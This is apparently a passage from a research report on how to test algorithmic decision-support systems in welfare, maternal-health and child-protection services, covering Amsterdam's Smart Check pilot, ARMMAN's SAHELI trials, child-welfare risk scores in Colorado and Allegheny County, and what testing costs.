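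Where the data are good enough, a doubly robust test can change which system an agency would choose. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) compared two models using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. One predicted whether a case would lead to another report given the decisions call workers had made, and the other predicted whether it would if nobody investigated. The first model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, but the second did better on the doubly robust test.

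Nobody can observe the missing outcomes, so the researchers looked for other evidence. On artificial data, where they knew both outcomes for every case, the doubly robust test came closest to the truth and the ordinary test picked the wrong model. They also looked at children whom the county had later placed outside the home. With half of all calls investigated, the first model would have screened out nearly 50% of these cases and the second 27%. This is good evidence that an ordinary retrospective test would have chosen the worse model. It still depends on the records capturing everything that influenced both the call workers' decisions and the children's risk, which Coston and colleagues acknowledge they cannot test.

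Rough estimates can also help train a system. Verma and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to tune the version of SAHELI designed to produce a good list of mothers to call rather than accurate probabilities. In a live trial with 3,000 mothers in each group, that version cut the loss of engagement by 31% compared with no calls, while the version tuned for accurate probabilities cut it by 10%. The trial supports the training method but did not check whether the off-policy estimates were correct.

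### When a system changes its own data

Records become harder to interpret once a system is in use, because its decisions affect the data used to train later versions. Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA, which predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk of replacing version 3 with version 4. Family doctors can see the version 3 scores and may act on high ones. If they prevent admissions, whatever made those patients high-risk looks harmless in the records used to train version 4. The new version could then give similar patients low scores, and doctors might withdraw the care that was keeping them out of hospital. The paper suggests showing doctors the higher of the two scores, although this would be slightly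 less accurate.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated how models perform after the use of a model has changed patient records, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. A model predicted which patients would die, simulated clinicians acted on its warnings, and the researchers retrained the model on the altered records. With sensitivity fixed so that the model identified 90% of the patients who died, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. When a mortality model was built after the simulated hospital had started using a different model, for kidney injury, its specificity fell by 8% to 15%. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the advice and how well the treatment worked, and they note that hospitals rarely know either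 in advance. The study shows that the loss of specificity can be large, but a hospital could not use it to predict its own loss.

A system can also fail to learn when its own choices determine which cases are investigated. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Two features of a claim contributed equally to fraud, but the insurer initially overrated one of them. It always picked claims with the highest values of both, so it never saw the effect of either one separately, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on the wrong values. A second simulated insurer picked claims at random, giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, and its estimates settled on the right values. A welfare office could do the same, but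 it would have to investigate some people it had little reason to suspect.

Monitoring a system's accuracy after launch won't reliably reveal these problems. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while its use does harm. If a charity stopped phoning the mothers a model predicted would drop out, more of them would drop out and the predictions would look very accurate. A fall in accuracy can be a sign that staff are preventing the bad outcomes the model predicted.

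### How many cases a test needs

New data from a shadow run, pilot or trial can fill some of the gaps, but only if there are enough cases. If a system handles n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 cases if there is one failure. A case also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure, and a family that the system wrongly passes over may never come to anyone's attention.

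Comparing a system with the existing process takes more people. Suppose 2% of clients currently come to harm, and a charity wants to know whether the system raises this to 3%. It accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

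That is about 7,600 people in total. A charity with 500 new clients a year would need 15 years to recruit them, and six years to collect 3,000 clean cases. If it split one year's clients into two groups of 250, it could reliably detect an increase in harm only if the rate rose from 2% to about 7%. The trial would probably miss a doubling of the rate, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence of safety.

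Changes in common outcomes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in missed appointments from 20% to 30% takes about 290 people per group, a number the same charity could reach in 14 months. The charity can therefore find out whether a system handles routine work, but for rare, serious harms it will need to pool cases with other charities or keep a person checking the decisions that could do the most damage.

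Even with 23,003 mothers, the ARMMAN trial left some doubt about whether SAHELI's choices of whom to call worked better than calling in list order. This was partly because health workers made only enough calls to reach about a fifth of the mothers in each of those two groups. The other four-fifths got no call, which diluted the difference between the groups. When only a fifth of a group can benefit, the average effect is a fifth of what it would be if everyone could, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many people.

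### Why a simulator inherits the gaps

These difficulties make simulation attractive. A simulator can give every modelled mother an outcome both with and without a call, run 100,000 cases, and follow effects that would take years to appear in records. In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, for example, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022) simulated an employment service that kept retraining its model on the records of who had found work. When the model took account of jobseekers' social group, the skills gap between two groups narrowed under all four ways of sharing out help. The people and the labour market were both invented, and the researchers conclude that judging a real system would require careful modelling of the labour market.

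Simulated outcomes usually come from the same records. Liang and colleagues point out that, at any given time, many or most of the mothers in a programme like ARMMAN's have never had a call from a health worker. Pooling data from other mothers is a sensible way to guess how they would respond, but if nobody has ever phoned a group, nobody can check that guess against the records. A simulator in which a call gives these women a 15% chance of listening fits the records exactly as well as one in which it gives them a 50% chance, so both would pass a validation check against those records.

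A few calls only narrow the range of plausible values, which in the example with 100 calls still runs from 0.19 to 0.41. A team can run the simulator at both ends of that range. If phoning this group does better than the existing process at both values, the gap in the records doesn't affect the decision. If it does better only at 0.41, the charity will have to phone some of these women to find out which option is better.

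## How have earlier test results held up in live use?

Few agencies publish both their early test results and their results from live use. Amsterdam published both for Smart Check, and the early results did not hold up. SAHELI and a child-protection score in Colorado both outperformed the existing process in randomised trials, though the margins are less certain than they appear from the headline figures.

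### What Amsterdam found before its pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It hoped to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find errors in a larger share of the applications it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and expected it to save €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, although they knew other facts could stand in for them.

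The city chose to measure bias by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports gives this figure and three others for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
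| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the city's measure, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city preferred the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Another city could reasonably have chosen a different measure from the table. When one group has more cases worth investigating than the other, a model that flags anyone wrongly can't produce equal results for both groups on all four measures. The percentages in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had something to investigate.

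Both figures are far above the roughly 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged in ordinary work, and that difference affects the false positive share. Suppose a model wrongly flags a quarter of the people who have nothing to investigate. The false positive share is 12.5% if such people make up half of a group, but about 23% if they make up 93% of it, even though the model is no worse at telling people apart.

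In the city's first check on recent applications, which had no consequences for applicants, the system was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

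The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases labelled not worth investigating. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data, in which a non-Western background was less strongly associated with errors.

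On paper, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and on one measure the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

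The experts had reinvestigated the applications that the original model flagged. If the reweighted model flagged different ones, the city needed new verdicts on those, but neither account mentions a second round of reinvestigation.

### What happened in the pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Smart Check increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. It was about as good as the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so it had lost its 20% advantage. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

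Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on cases worth investigating. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. It matches the pattern the city had found in its caseworkers, so it might come partly from the applications or from how staff judged them, but neither account establishes this.

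Chance may also have played a part, because 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing groups. For example, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap of that size would arise about one time in six even if the model treated both groups alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing.

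Published accounts of the pilot differ on basic facts such as its start date, even though Lighthouse Reports took part in the investigation behind both main accounts. According to the Pulitzer Center article, officials had set the start for March 2023, but Lighthouse's methodology gives June and the city's Algorithm Register entry gives April.

The methodology and the article also differ on who reviewed the files. According to the methodology, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but according to the article, a human reviewed the same application at the same time. If the article is right, the city could compare the model and its caseworkers on the same files. The confusion may have arisen because, according to the register entry, an employee checked each flag. That check was not independent, since the employee already knew that the model had flagged the file.

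Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in fall 2024, which may refer to a later, final decision. Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. That was a fair summary of the early tests, but the pilot's results contradicted it.

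### ARMMAN's first two trials

ARMMAN's researchers measured success in "engagement drops". They compared each mother's engagement status each week with her status at the start, then added up the differences. A drop is therefore one lost week of listening, and a mother who starts listening again offsets another mother's loss in the total.

In the first trial, the 7,667 mothers who got no extra calls lost 1,944 weeks of listening over seven weeks. Mate and colleagues found that SAHELI's forerunner saved 622 of those weeks, while phoning mothers in list order (round-robin calling) saved 101. The system's p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) was 0.044 against no extra calls and 0.098 against round-robin calling, so only the first difference met the usual 0.05 threshold.

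The paper on this trial estimates that the system saved 0.0819 weeks per mother compared with no calls, and 0.0068 compared with round-robin calling. The second figure is probably a misprint. The system saved 521 more weeks than round-robin calling in groups of 7,668, which is 0.068 weeks per mother, ten times the printed figure. Verma and colleagues repeat the printed figure in their 2026 chapter. The percentages are consistent with the totals, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

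The second trial split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups to compare SAHELI's two training methods with no calls. The "two-stage" version was tuned for accurate probabilities, and the "decision-focused" version for a good list of mothers to call. Health workers phoned 300 mothers a week in each version's group for six weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening.

| | First trial: system | First trial: round-robin | Second trial: decision-focused | Second trial: two-stage |
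|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers in the group | 7,668 | 7,668 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Calls (approximate) | 1,575 | 1,575 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Weeks of listening saved | 622 | 101 | 560 | 181 |
| Reduction in engagement drops | 32% | 5% | 31% | 10% |
| Weeks saved per call | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Verma and colleagues class the system in the first trial as a two-stage method too, so two-stage ranking saved about 0.4 weeks per call in the first trial and 0.1 in the second. Some decline is natural, because 300 calls a week in a group of 3,000 reach further down the list, to mothers whom a call is less likely to help. The mothers and the length of follow-up also differed, and the details of the model may have too. Still, a charity that had relied on the first trial to predict the second would have expected far more benefit per call than it got.

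The chapter gives no p-values for the second trial. If outcomes varied between mothers as much as they did in the first trial, the 31% reduction would be hard to explain by chance, the 10% reduction could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the two methods would be borderline statistically significant. This is a rough calculation, and outcomes probably varied more if the researchers followed the mothers for longer.

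Neither trial tested a simple rule of phoning only mothers who had stopped listening. In the first week of the first trial, all of the system's calls went to such mothers, compared with 64% of the round-robin calls. Part of the system's advantage may therefore come from not phoning people who were already listening, which needs no AI. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because 31.2% of the disengaged mothers the system picked that week were engaged by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those picked by round-robin. Some of that difference could come from women who would have started listening again without a call.

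### Simulated gains against field gains

None of the ARMMAN trial papers gives a simulated forecast that can be checked against the field results. Mate and colleagues ran simulations but reported the results on a scale where making no calls scores 0 and their own system scores 100. Readers can use this scale to compare other rules with the system, but not to tell how many weeks of listening the system would save.

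Their main simulated finding was that the greedy rule, which looks only one week ahead, could do worse than phoning mothers at random. This occurred in an artificial population of mothers who would drop out for good and mothers who would return without help. In the simulation by Liang and colleagues, the greedy rule roughly matched the Whittle index. The results probably differ because the populations were different. A field trial could show which simulation was closer to the truth, but neither ARMMAN trial included a greedy rule.

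Smart Check is the closest example to a forecast that can be compared with a result from live use. The forecast of a 20% gain in accuracy came from an internal test rather than a simulation, and the actual gain was roughly zero.

### From listening to health

SAHELI aims to improve mothers' health by getting them to listen to messages. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 34,453 mothers intended to measure the effect on what mothers know and do. Average listening rose by 3.6% among the mothers picked for calls and fell by 8.5% among similar mothers in the control group. Interviewers who didn't know which group a mother was in then asked her about her health and her baby. They completed 1,554 interviews according to the 2026 chapter, or 1,551 according to the table in the original study.

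The researchers highlight three improvements, all of them among mothers who had registered in the first two of three monthly groups.

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after delivery | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

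Both papers report all three results as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold. The study also reports p-values for 22 questions, two of which fall below 0.05. If the calls had no effect, about one would do so by chance, and two or more would do so about 30% of the time if the questions were independent. The third monthly group showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to those mothers already listening more.

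The birth weight result has the smallest p-value, but it is hard to interpret. Only "2.5" or "more than 2.5" counts as correct, so a mother who accurately remembered that her baby weighed less would apparently get no credit. The score therefore depends on how much the babies weighed as well as on what their mothers knew.

The comparison is also weak because the researchers surveyed treated mothers only if they had answered the health worker's call, which 3,469 of 4,495 did. Nobody had phoned the control group, so the researchers could not exclude the women who would have missed such a call. They matched mothers with similar Whittle indices to make the groups more comparable, but women who answer calls may also be more likely to take their pills. The trial provides only weak evidence that calls change what mothers do, although it provides good evidence that they keep mothers listening.

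### A risk score for child protection

The tool that Grimon and Mills tested with child-protection workers in Colorado rates each child from 1 to 20 according to the chance of being removed from home within two years. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 past records. Given one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, it rates the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports, and the trial randomly determined which households' scores they could see. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, which kept the two groups separate over time. The teams could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

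The researchers measured outcomes with hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the tool's developers had used. They combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. Children in the group with the score did better on this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children who were placed in foster care during the trial and those who were not. The 21% fall in injury admissions had a p-value of 0.068.

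All six kinds of visit fell, which is reassuring, but none of the decreases was significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers registered the six measures in advance but did not say how they would combine them. When they tried several other ways, the effect was similar, with p = 0.100 in the weakest version. The evidence that the score helped is reasonably good, but the 21% figure is imprecise.

The score helped teams make better choices about which reports to investigate, but surprisingly, they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, and on 6% when it did not. The notes suggest that the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for recent changes. Workers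 could also consider the current allegation, which the score can't include.

A simulation that assumed workers always investigate the children with the highest scores would not have shown this. Grimon and Mills could not legally test such a rule, so they estimated its effects. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. It was clearer that relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it.

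Trial results also need checking. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in the gaps between disadvantaged children and others. The researchers later found that the significance came from a software error. Their estimates still show large reductions, but these could be due to chance. An earlier draft also reported that workers who had the score became slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

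In a second trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County, in the US, a risk score for some of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In Colorado, by contrast, high-scoring children did not get more investigations or services, and the trial found no clear change in later reports. Both trials support giving staff a score, but an agency could not have used either to predict how staff in the other county would respond.

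### Which test caught which fault

Amsterdam's consequence-free check revealed the original bias before it could harm anyone, which is a strong argument for running such a check. The pilot revealed the excess of investigations, but a cheaper test could have done so. The city knew that its training cases were unrepresentative, and a shadow run over an ordinary month would have shown how many applications the model flagged. A shadow run with expert review could also have revealed the reversed bias if it arose because recent applications were different, but only a live test would have revealed it if the cause was that staff judged files differently in live use.

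Randomised trials showed that round-robin calling achieved little and that child-protection workers did not follow the score, neither of which could have been learned from past records. Ordinary faults also appeared in live use. In Colorado, the score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children who were supposed to have one, and a coding error affected how the software assigned some families to groups.

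Simulation caught none of the faults described here. This is weak evidence against simulation, because Amsterdam and Colorado do not appear to have used it, and ARMMAN's researchers did not publish a forecast that live results could have proved wrong. No system went through all five kinds of test, so nobody can say which one would have caught a given fault first.

These systems are also an unusual sample. Smart Check is well known because the city opened its code to journalists and the pilot then failed. ARMMAN's results come largely from the team that built SAHELI, and the Colorado trial is part of a research programme that the tool's developer helps lead. An agency that drops a system after a shadow run, or runs one for years without incident, has little reason to publish anything. The cases show that a good early result can disappear in live use, but not how often this happens.

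## What does testing cost, and what has it cost to skip it?

An agency that puts a decision-support system into use pays for six kinds of work: formulating the problem, gathering data, building a model, testing it, integrating it with the agency's own software and procedures, and monitoring it once it is live. Few agencies publish their spending, and those that do rarely divide it this way. The most detailed budget comes from Allegheny County, but it doesn't list the cost of testing before launch separately.

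### One itemised budget

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives children named in a report to the county's child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20, which call screeners consider when deciding whether to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) puts the cost of the first version at $1,185,424.

| Contractor | Work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
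| Auckland University of Technology | Methodology and model design | $500,000 | 42% |
| Deloitte | Technology | $280,000 | 24% |
| Stanford University | Impact evaluation | $310,000 | 26% |
| Hornby Zeller Associates | Process evaluation | $95,424 | 8% |

The two evaluations took 34% of the money, but both studied the tool after it went live in August 2016. Stanford looked at whether screening decisions became more accurate and consistent, and Hornby Zeller looked at how well staff understood the score and whether they used it.

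The county also tested the tool before launch. The Auckland-led team compared scores with hospital records and found that 0.65% of children with the highest score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03% of those with the lowest. Just before launch, researchers scored the same people on their own computers and on the county's to check that the county's software was running the model correctly. The $500,000 for methodology and model design probably paid for this work. If so, testing before launch cost between almost nothing and 42% of the total, and probably much less than 42%, because the same contract paid for the model. Adding the later evaluations gives a range of 34% to 76%. We can't tell from the budget whether testing was the largest item, and the answer may depend on whether evaluation after launch counts as testing.

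The budget includes little for data because the county already had a system linking records from 21 sources. According to the Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017), the system held more than 640 million records on about a million people, and a child advocate told the newspaper that few other communities had anything like it. A county without such a system might spend more on data than on everything in the table combined. The table also omits the cost of the county's own staff, who held community meetings before launch and have reviewed monthly quality reports since.

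The newspaper gave earlier figures of $781,073 for research and development and $224,858 for evaluations. In the 2019 budget, development was almost exactly the same, but evaluation was 80% higher. The earlier evaluation figure may have covered only some of the contracts. Even so, an agency that copied the 2017 budget would have set aside 22% for evaluation, when the final share was 34%.

The expense recurred when the county replaced the first version after 27 months, because the new model needed its own validation. The $1,185,424 does not include that work. The county also had to lower its published accuracy figure to 70% because, in some of the early testing, the researchers had split their data in a way that made the model look more accurate than it was.

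### Amsterdam and ARMMAN

Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city produced these figures only after journalists asked, and warned that the total was an estimate because existing teams had built the system in-house. It did not break down the €500,000 by task, so it is unclear how much it spent on the bias checks, the expert reinvestigations or the pilot. The whole project cost about €334 for each of the nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot, a figure that would have fallen if the system had stayed in use.

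Verma and colleagues give dates for SAHELI but no budget. The project began in spring 2020 and the system went into service in April 2022. The first randomised trial took seven weeks, about a fifteenth of that time. That share is a poor guide to the trial's cost, because a trial can take a lot of preparation and many people can work on it at once. Testing also continued after launch, and the project ran until summer 2025.

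According to the chapter, the charity had to be as involved as the researchers in checking SAHELI's output, and together they found problems in the software and procedures around the model. A research grant may not cover the time the charity spends on this work.

The cost of a randomised trial depends largely on how the agency measures the result. ARMMAN's first trial used listening records that the charity already collected. For the later trial on health behaviour, interviewers called 3,024 mothers and completed 1,554 interviews. None of the ARMMAN trials described here has a published cost, but assuming each completed interview took an hour of paid time, including failed calls and data entry, the survey alone would have taken one person most of a working year.

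### Official estimates for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in 2021. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the Commission, estimated that meeting five planned requirements would cost €29,277 a year for an average AI system. That is about 17% of the €170,000 the researchers assumed a typical system was worth.

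Robustness and accuracy, the requirement closest to testing, cost the most of the five at €10,733, or 37% of the total. Human oversight came second at €7,764. The rest of the money went on documentation, information for users and training data quality.

This is the closest thing to an official finding that testing costs the most, but it is weak support for the claim. It counts only the cost of complying with the law, not the cost of formulating the problem or building the model. The €10,733 would also buy very little testing. It covers about 79 hours of administrative work, a twentieth of a data scientist's time for a year and €5,000 for outside security tests. The researchers list controlled studies in real-world conditions among the activities a company might need, but this sum could not pay for a sizeable one. By comparison, Stanford's evaluation in Allegheny County cost $310,000.

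The researchers priced administrative labour at €32 an hour. When they presented related estimates at a workshop, most of the experts there said €32 was too low for people who work on AI. Doubling the rate would raise the yearly total to about €40,000.

Certification by an outside body would cost about €23,000 for a new system, according to a separate calculation. To check that figure, the researchers looked at what companies paid to test other products, such as laptops, lifts and gardening equipment. These costs ranged from €100 to €1 million. The researchers settled on €10,000 for a company that already had testing facilities. The workshop experts did not endorse this figure and thought testing might cost more, because there were no agreed common procedures for testing AI.

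The largest dispute was over quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to control how it develops and checks its products. The study put the cost of setting one up at €80,000 to €160,000, with an audit that could add €65,100. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says he counted this expense. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading, because most companies making AI already have such a system. That may be true of software companies, but a charity or city department that builds its own tool is less likely to have one, so an estimate that leaves out this cost could be far too low for the social sector.

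Mueller also said the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the original study, called this factually incorrect and said Mueller had probably applied the 17% to the highest estimate of all AI investment. The Act's main duties apply only to some AI systems, so CEPS has the better argument about the total, but this doesn't show what a single public agency would pay.

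These are all forecasts. The law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A European Parliament briefing (2026) reports that missing standards and guidance have already made the burden on businesses and public authorities heavier than expected.

### Why a small programme pays more per person

Much of the cost of testing hardly changes with the number of people a programme serves. Whether the simulator represents 500 mothers or 500,000, a team has to define the states, estimate the probabilities and check the code. Simulating more mothers takes only more computer time.

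A randomised trial also needs about as many people in a small charity as in a national programme. Detecting a rise in harm from 2% to 3%, as in the earlier example, would take about 7,600 people in either.

Testing costs F ÷ N + v per person, where F is the fixed cost, N is the number of people served and v is the extra cost for each person. Suppose a simulator and a shadow run cost €100,000 and v is close to zero. Testing would then cost about €0.29 per person for the 350,000 mothers SAHELI has reached, but €200 per person for a charity with 500 clients. That could be more than the charity spends on helping each client.

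In 2017, Allegheny County received 11,751 reports of the general kind the tool was designed for. The $405,424 spent on evaluation comes to about $35 per report. A county with a tenth as many reports would pay $345 per report for the same evaluation and would have to wait longer for enough cases.

Some costs rise with the number of people. Expert reinvestigation, as in Amsterdam, costs money for every file, and a pilot takes staff time for every client. But a small programme can't save much by reviewing fewer cases, because it would learn less about how often the system goes wrong. The cost of monitoring is also partly fixed, since someone has to write and read the monthly report even when it covers few cases.

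A small programme also has less to gain. If a better ranking is worth €20 a year per client, it brings €7 million a year to a programme with 350,000 clients and €10,000 to a charity with 500. The charity would need ten years to recover the cost of a €100,000 test, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Sharing one test among several charities could still make sense if their clients and services are similar enough for the result to apply to all of them.

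### Does testing dominate?

None of these figures supports the claim that testing before deployment is the largest cost. Allegheny County's budget combines testing with model design, Amsterdam did not break down its spending, and Verma and colleagues give no costs for SAHELI. The EU study compares the cost of testing only with the costs of other legal duties. Zhao and colleagues, who make the claim, say that researchers often need many rounds of discussion with a non-profit, and a field trip, just to formulate the problem.

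How far projects get offers some indirect evidence about the cost of testing. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* classed 46 of its 112 papers as conceptual, meaning that they described a system without trying it. Another 33 stopped at simulation, 28 reported a small test or field deployment, and the remaining few had mixed or unclear status. So more than half of the 61 papers that reached simulation or a real-world test went no further than simulation. Those teams had already built a simulator, so something else must have kept them from going live. They may have lacked a partner organisation, money for fieldwork or permission to use real clients, or they may never have planned to go further.

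The 46 conceptual papers fit the opposite explanation equally well, because the cost of building a simulator may have deterred some of those teams. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* has no data on costs or on why projects stopped. It also counts papers rather than projects, so a system that one team simulated in 2023 and deployed in 2025 could appear as a simulation or not at all. Two language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and a researcher checked 50 of them, including many of the hardest to classify. The researcher agreed with each model 70% of the time on how far a project had got. The totals are reliable enough to show that few projects reach the field, but small differences between categories are not reliable.

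In the review, 25% of papers since 2023 reported some real-world use, compared with 28% of earlier ones. Large language models have made software much quicker to write, so the share should have risen if building a system or its simulator were the main obstacle. The numbers are small, and some recent projects have had little time to reach the field, but the comparison shows no sign that faster programming has helped more projects reach real users.

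The evidence shows at most that testing can be a substantial cost, especially when it includes evaluation in live use. An agency could find its own figure by asking staff and contractors to record their hours under the six headings. This would cost little, and a few such records would provide better evidence about the claim than all the published estimates.

### When a faulty system goes live

Weak testing also harms people, usually people other than those responsible for the testing. The Pulitzer Center reports that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud after the state began using an algorithm. In the Netherlands, the government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some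 into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Even if each wrongly accused parent lost only €1,000, which is surely too low for families who fell into debt, the total loss would be about €35 million. A €500,000 test would therefore have been worth paying for if it had even a 1.5% chance of preventing the scandal.

It is harder to say whether a test would have prevented it. The Pulitzer Center mentions both cases only briefly and doesn't say what either government had tested. An algorithm can select people unfairly, but officials still decide how much proof to demand, how heavily to penalise a mistake and whether to listen to an appeal. Testing the software alone would not change those decisions.

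Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows the difference between finding a fault and acting on it. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than AI. The rule took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, would average A$1,000 a fortnight. They would appear to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing in those fortnights.

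Checking one invented claimant's case by hand could have exposed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, without a simulator or a trial. But a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. A test helps only if someone has the power to stop the launch and is willing to use it. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million.

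These scandals also can't show how likely a serious fault is, because journalists and inquiries investigate the systems that go badly wrong, and hardly anyone counts the agencies that skipped testing and had no trouble. The scandals can help an agency judge how much harm a fault could do, but it also needs to know the probability of that harm when deciding whether to pay for a test.

### A worked decision

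In this example with invented numbers, an agency is considering a test that costs €500,000. It believes there is a 20% chance that its new system has a serious fault, which would cause €5 million of harm. The test would catch 70% of such faults, and the agency would then fix the system or abandon it at no further cost.

Without the test, the expected harm is 0.20 × €5 million = €1 million. The test removes 70% of that harm, so it is worth €700,000. This is €200,000 more than the test costs, so the agency should run it.

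Now suppose the test delays the launch by three months, and the system would save €2.4 million a year, the amount Amsterdam expected from Smart Check. The delay loses €600,000 in savings if the system is sound and, we assume, nothing if it is faulty. The system has an 80% chance of being sound, so the expected cost of the delay is €480,000. This brings the total cost of the test to €980,000, which is €280,000 more than the test is worth.

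As a formula, with c for the share of faults the test catches, p for the chance of a fault, H for the harm, T for the price of the test and D for the savings lost to delay:

Net value of the test = c × p × H − T − (1 − p) × D

| Case | Harm avoided | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | €700,000 | €500,000 | +€200,000 |
| Three-month delay | €700,000 | €980,000 | −€280,000 |
| Three-month delay, but a sound system has only a 50% chance of delivering the savings | €700,000 | €740,000 | −€40,000 |
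| Three-month delay, harm of €10 million | €1,400,000 | €980,000 | +€420,000 |
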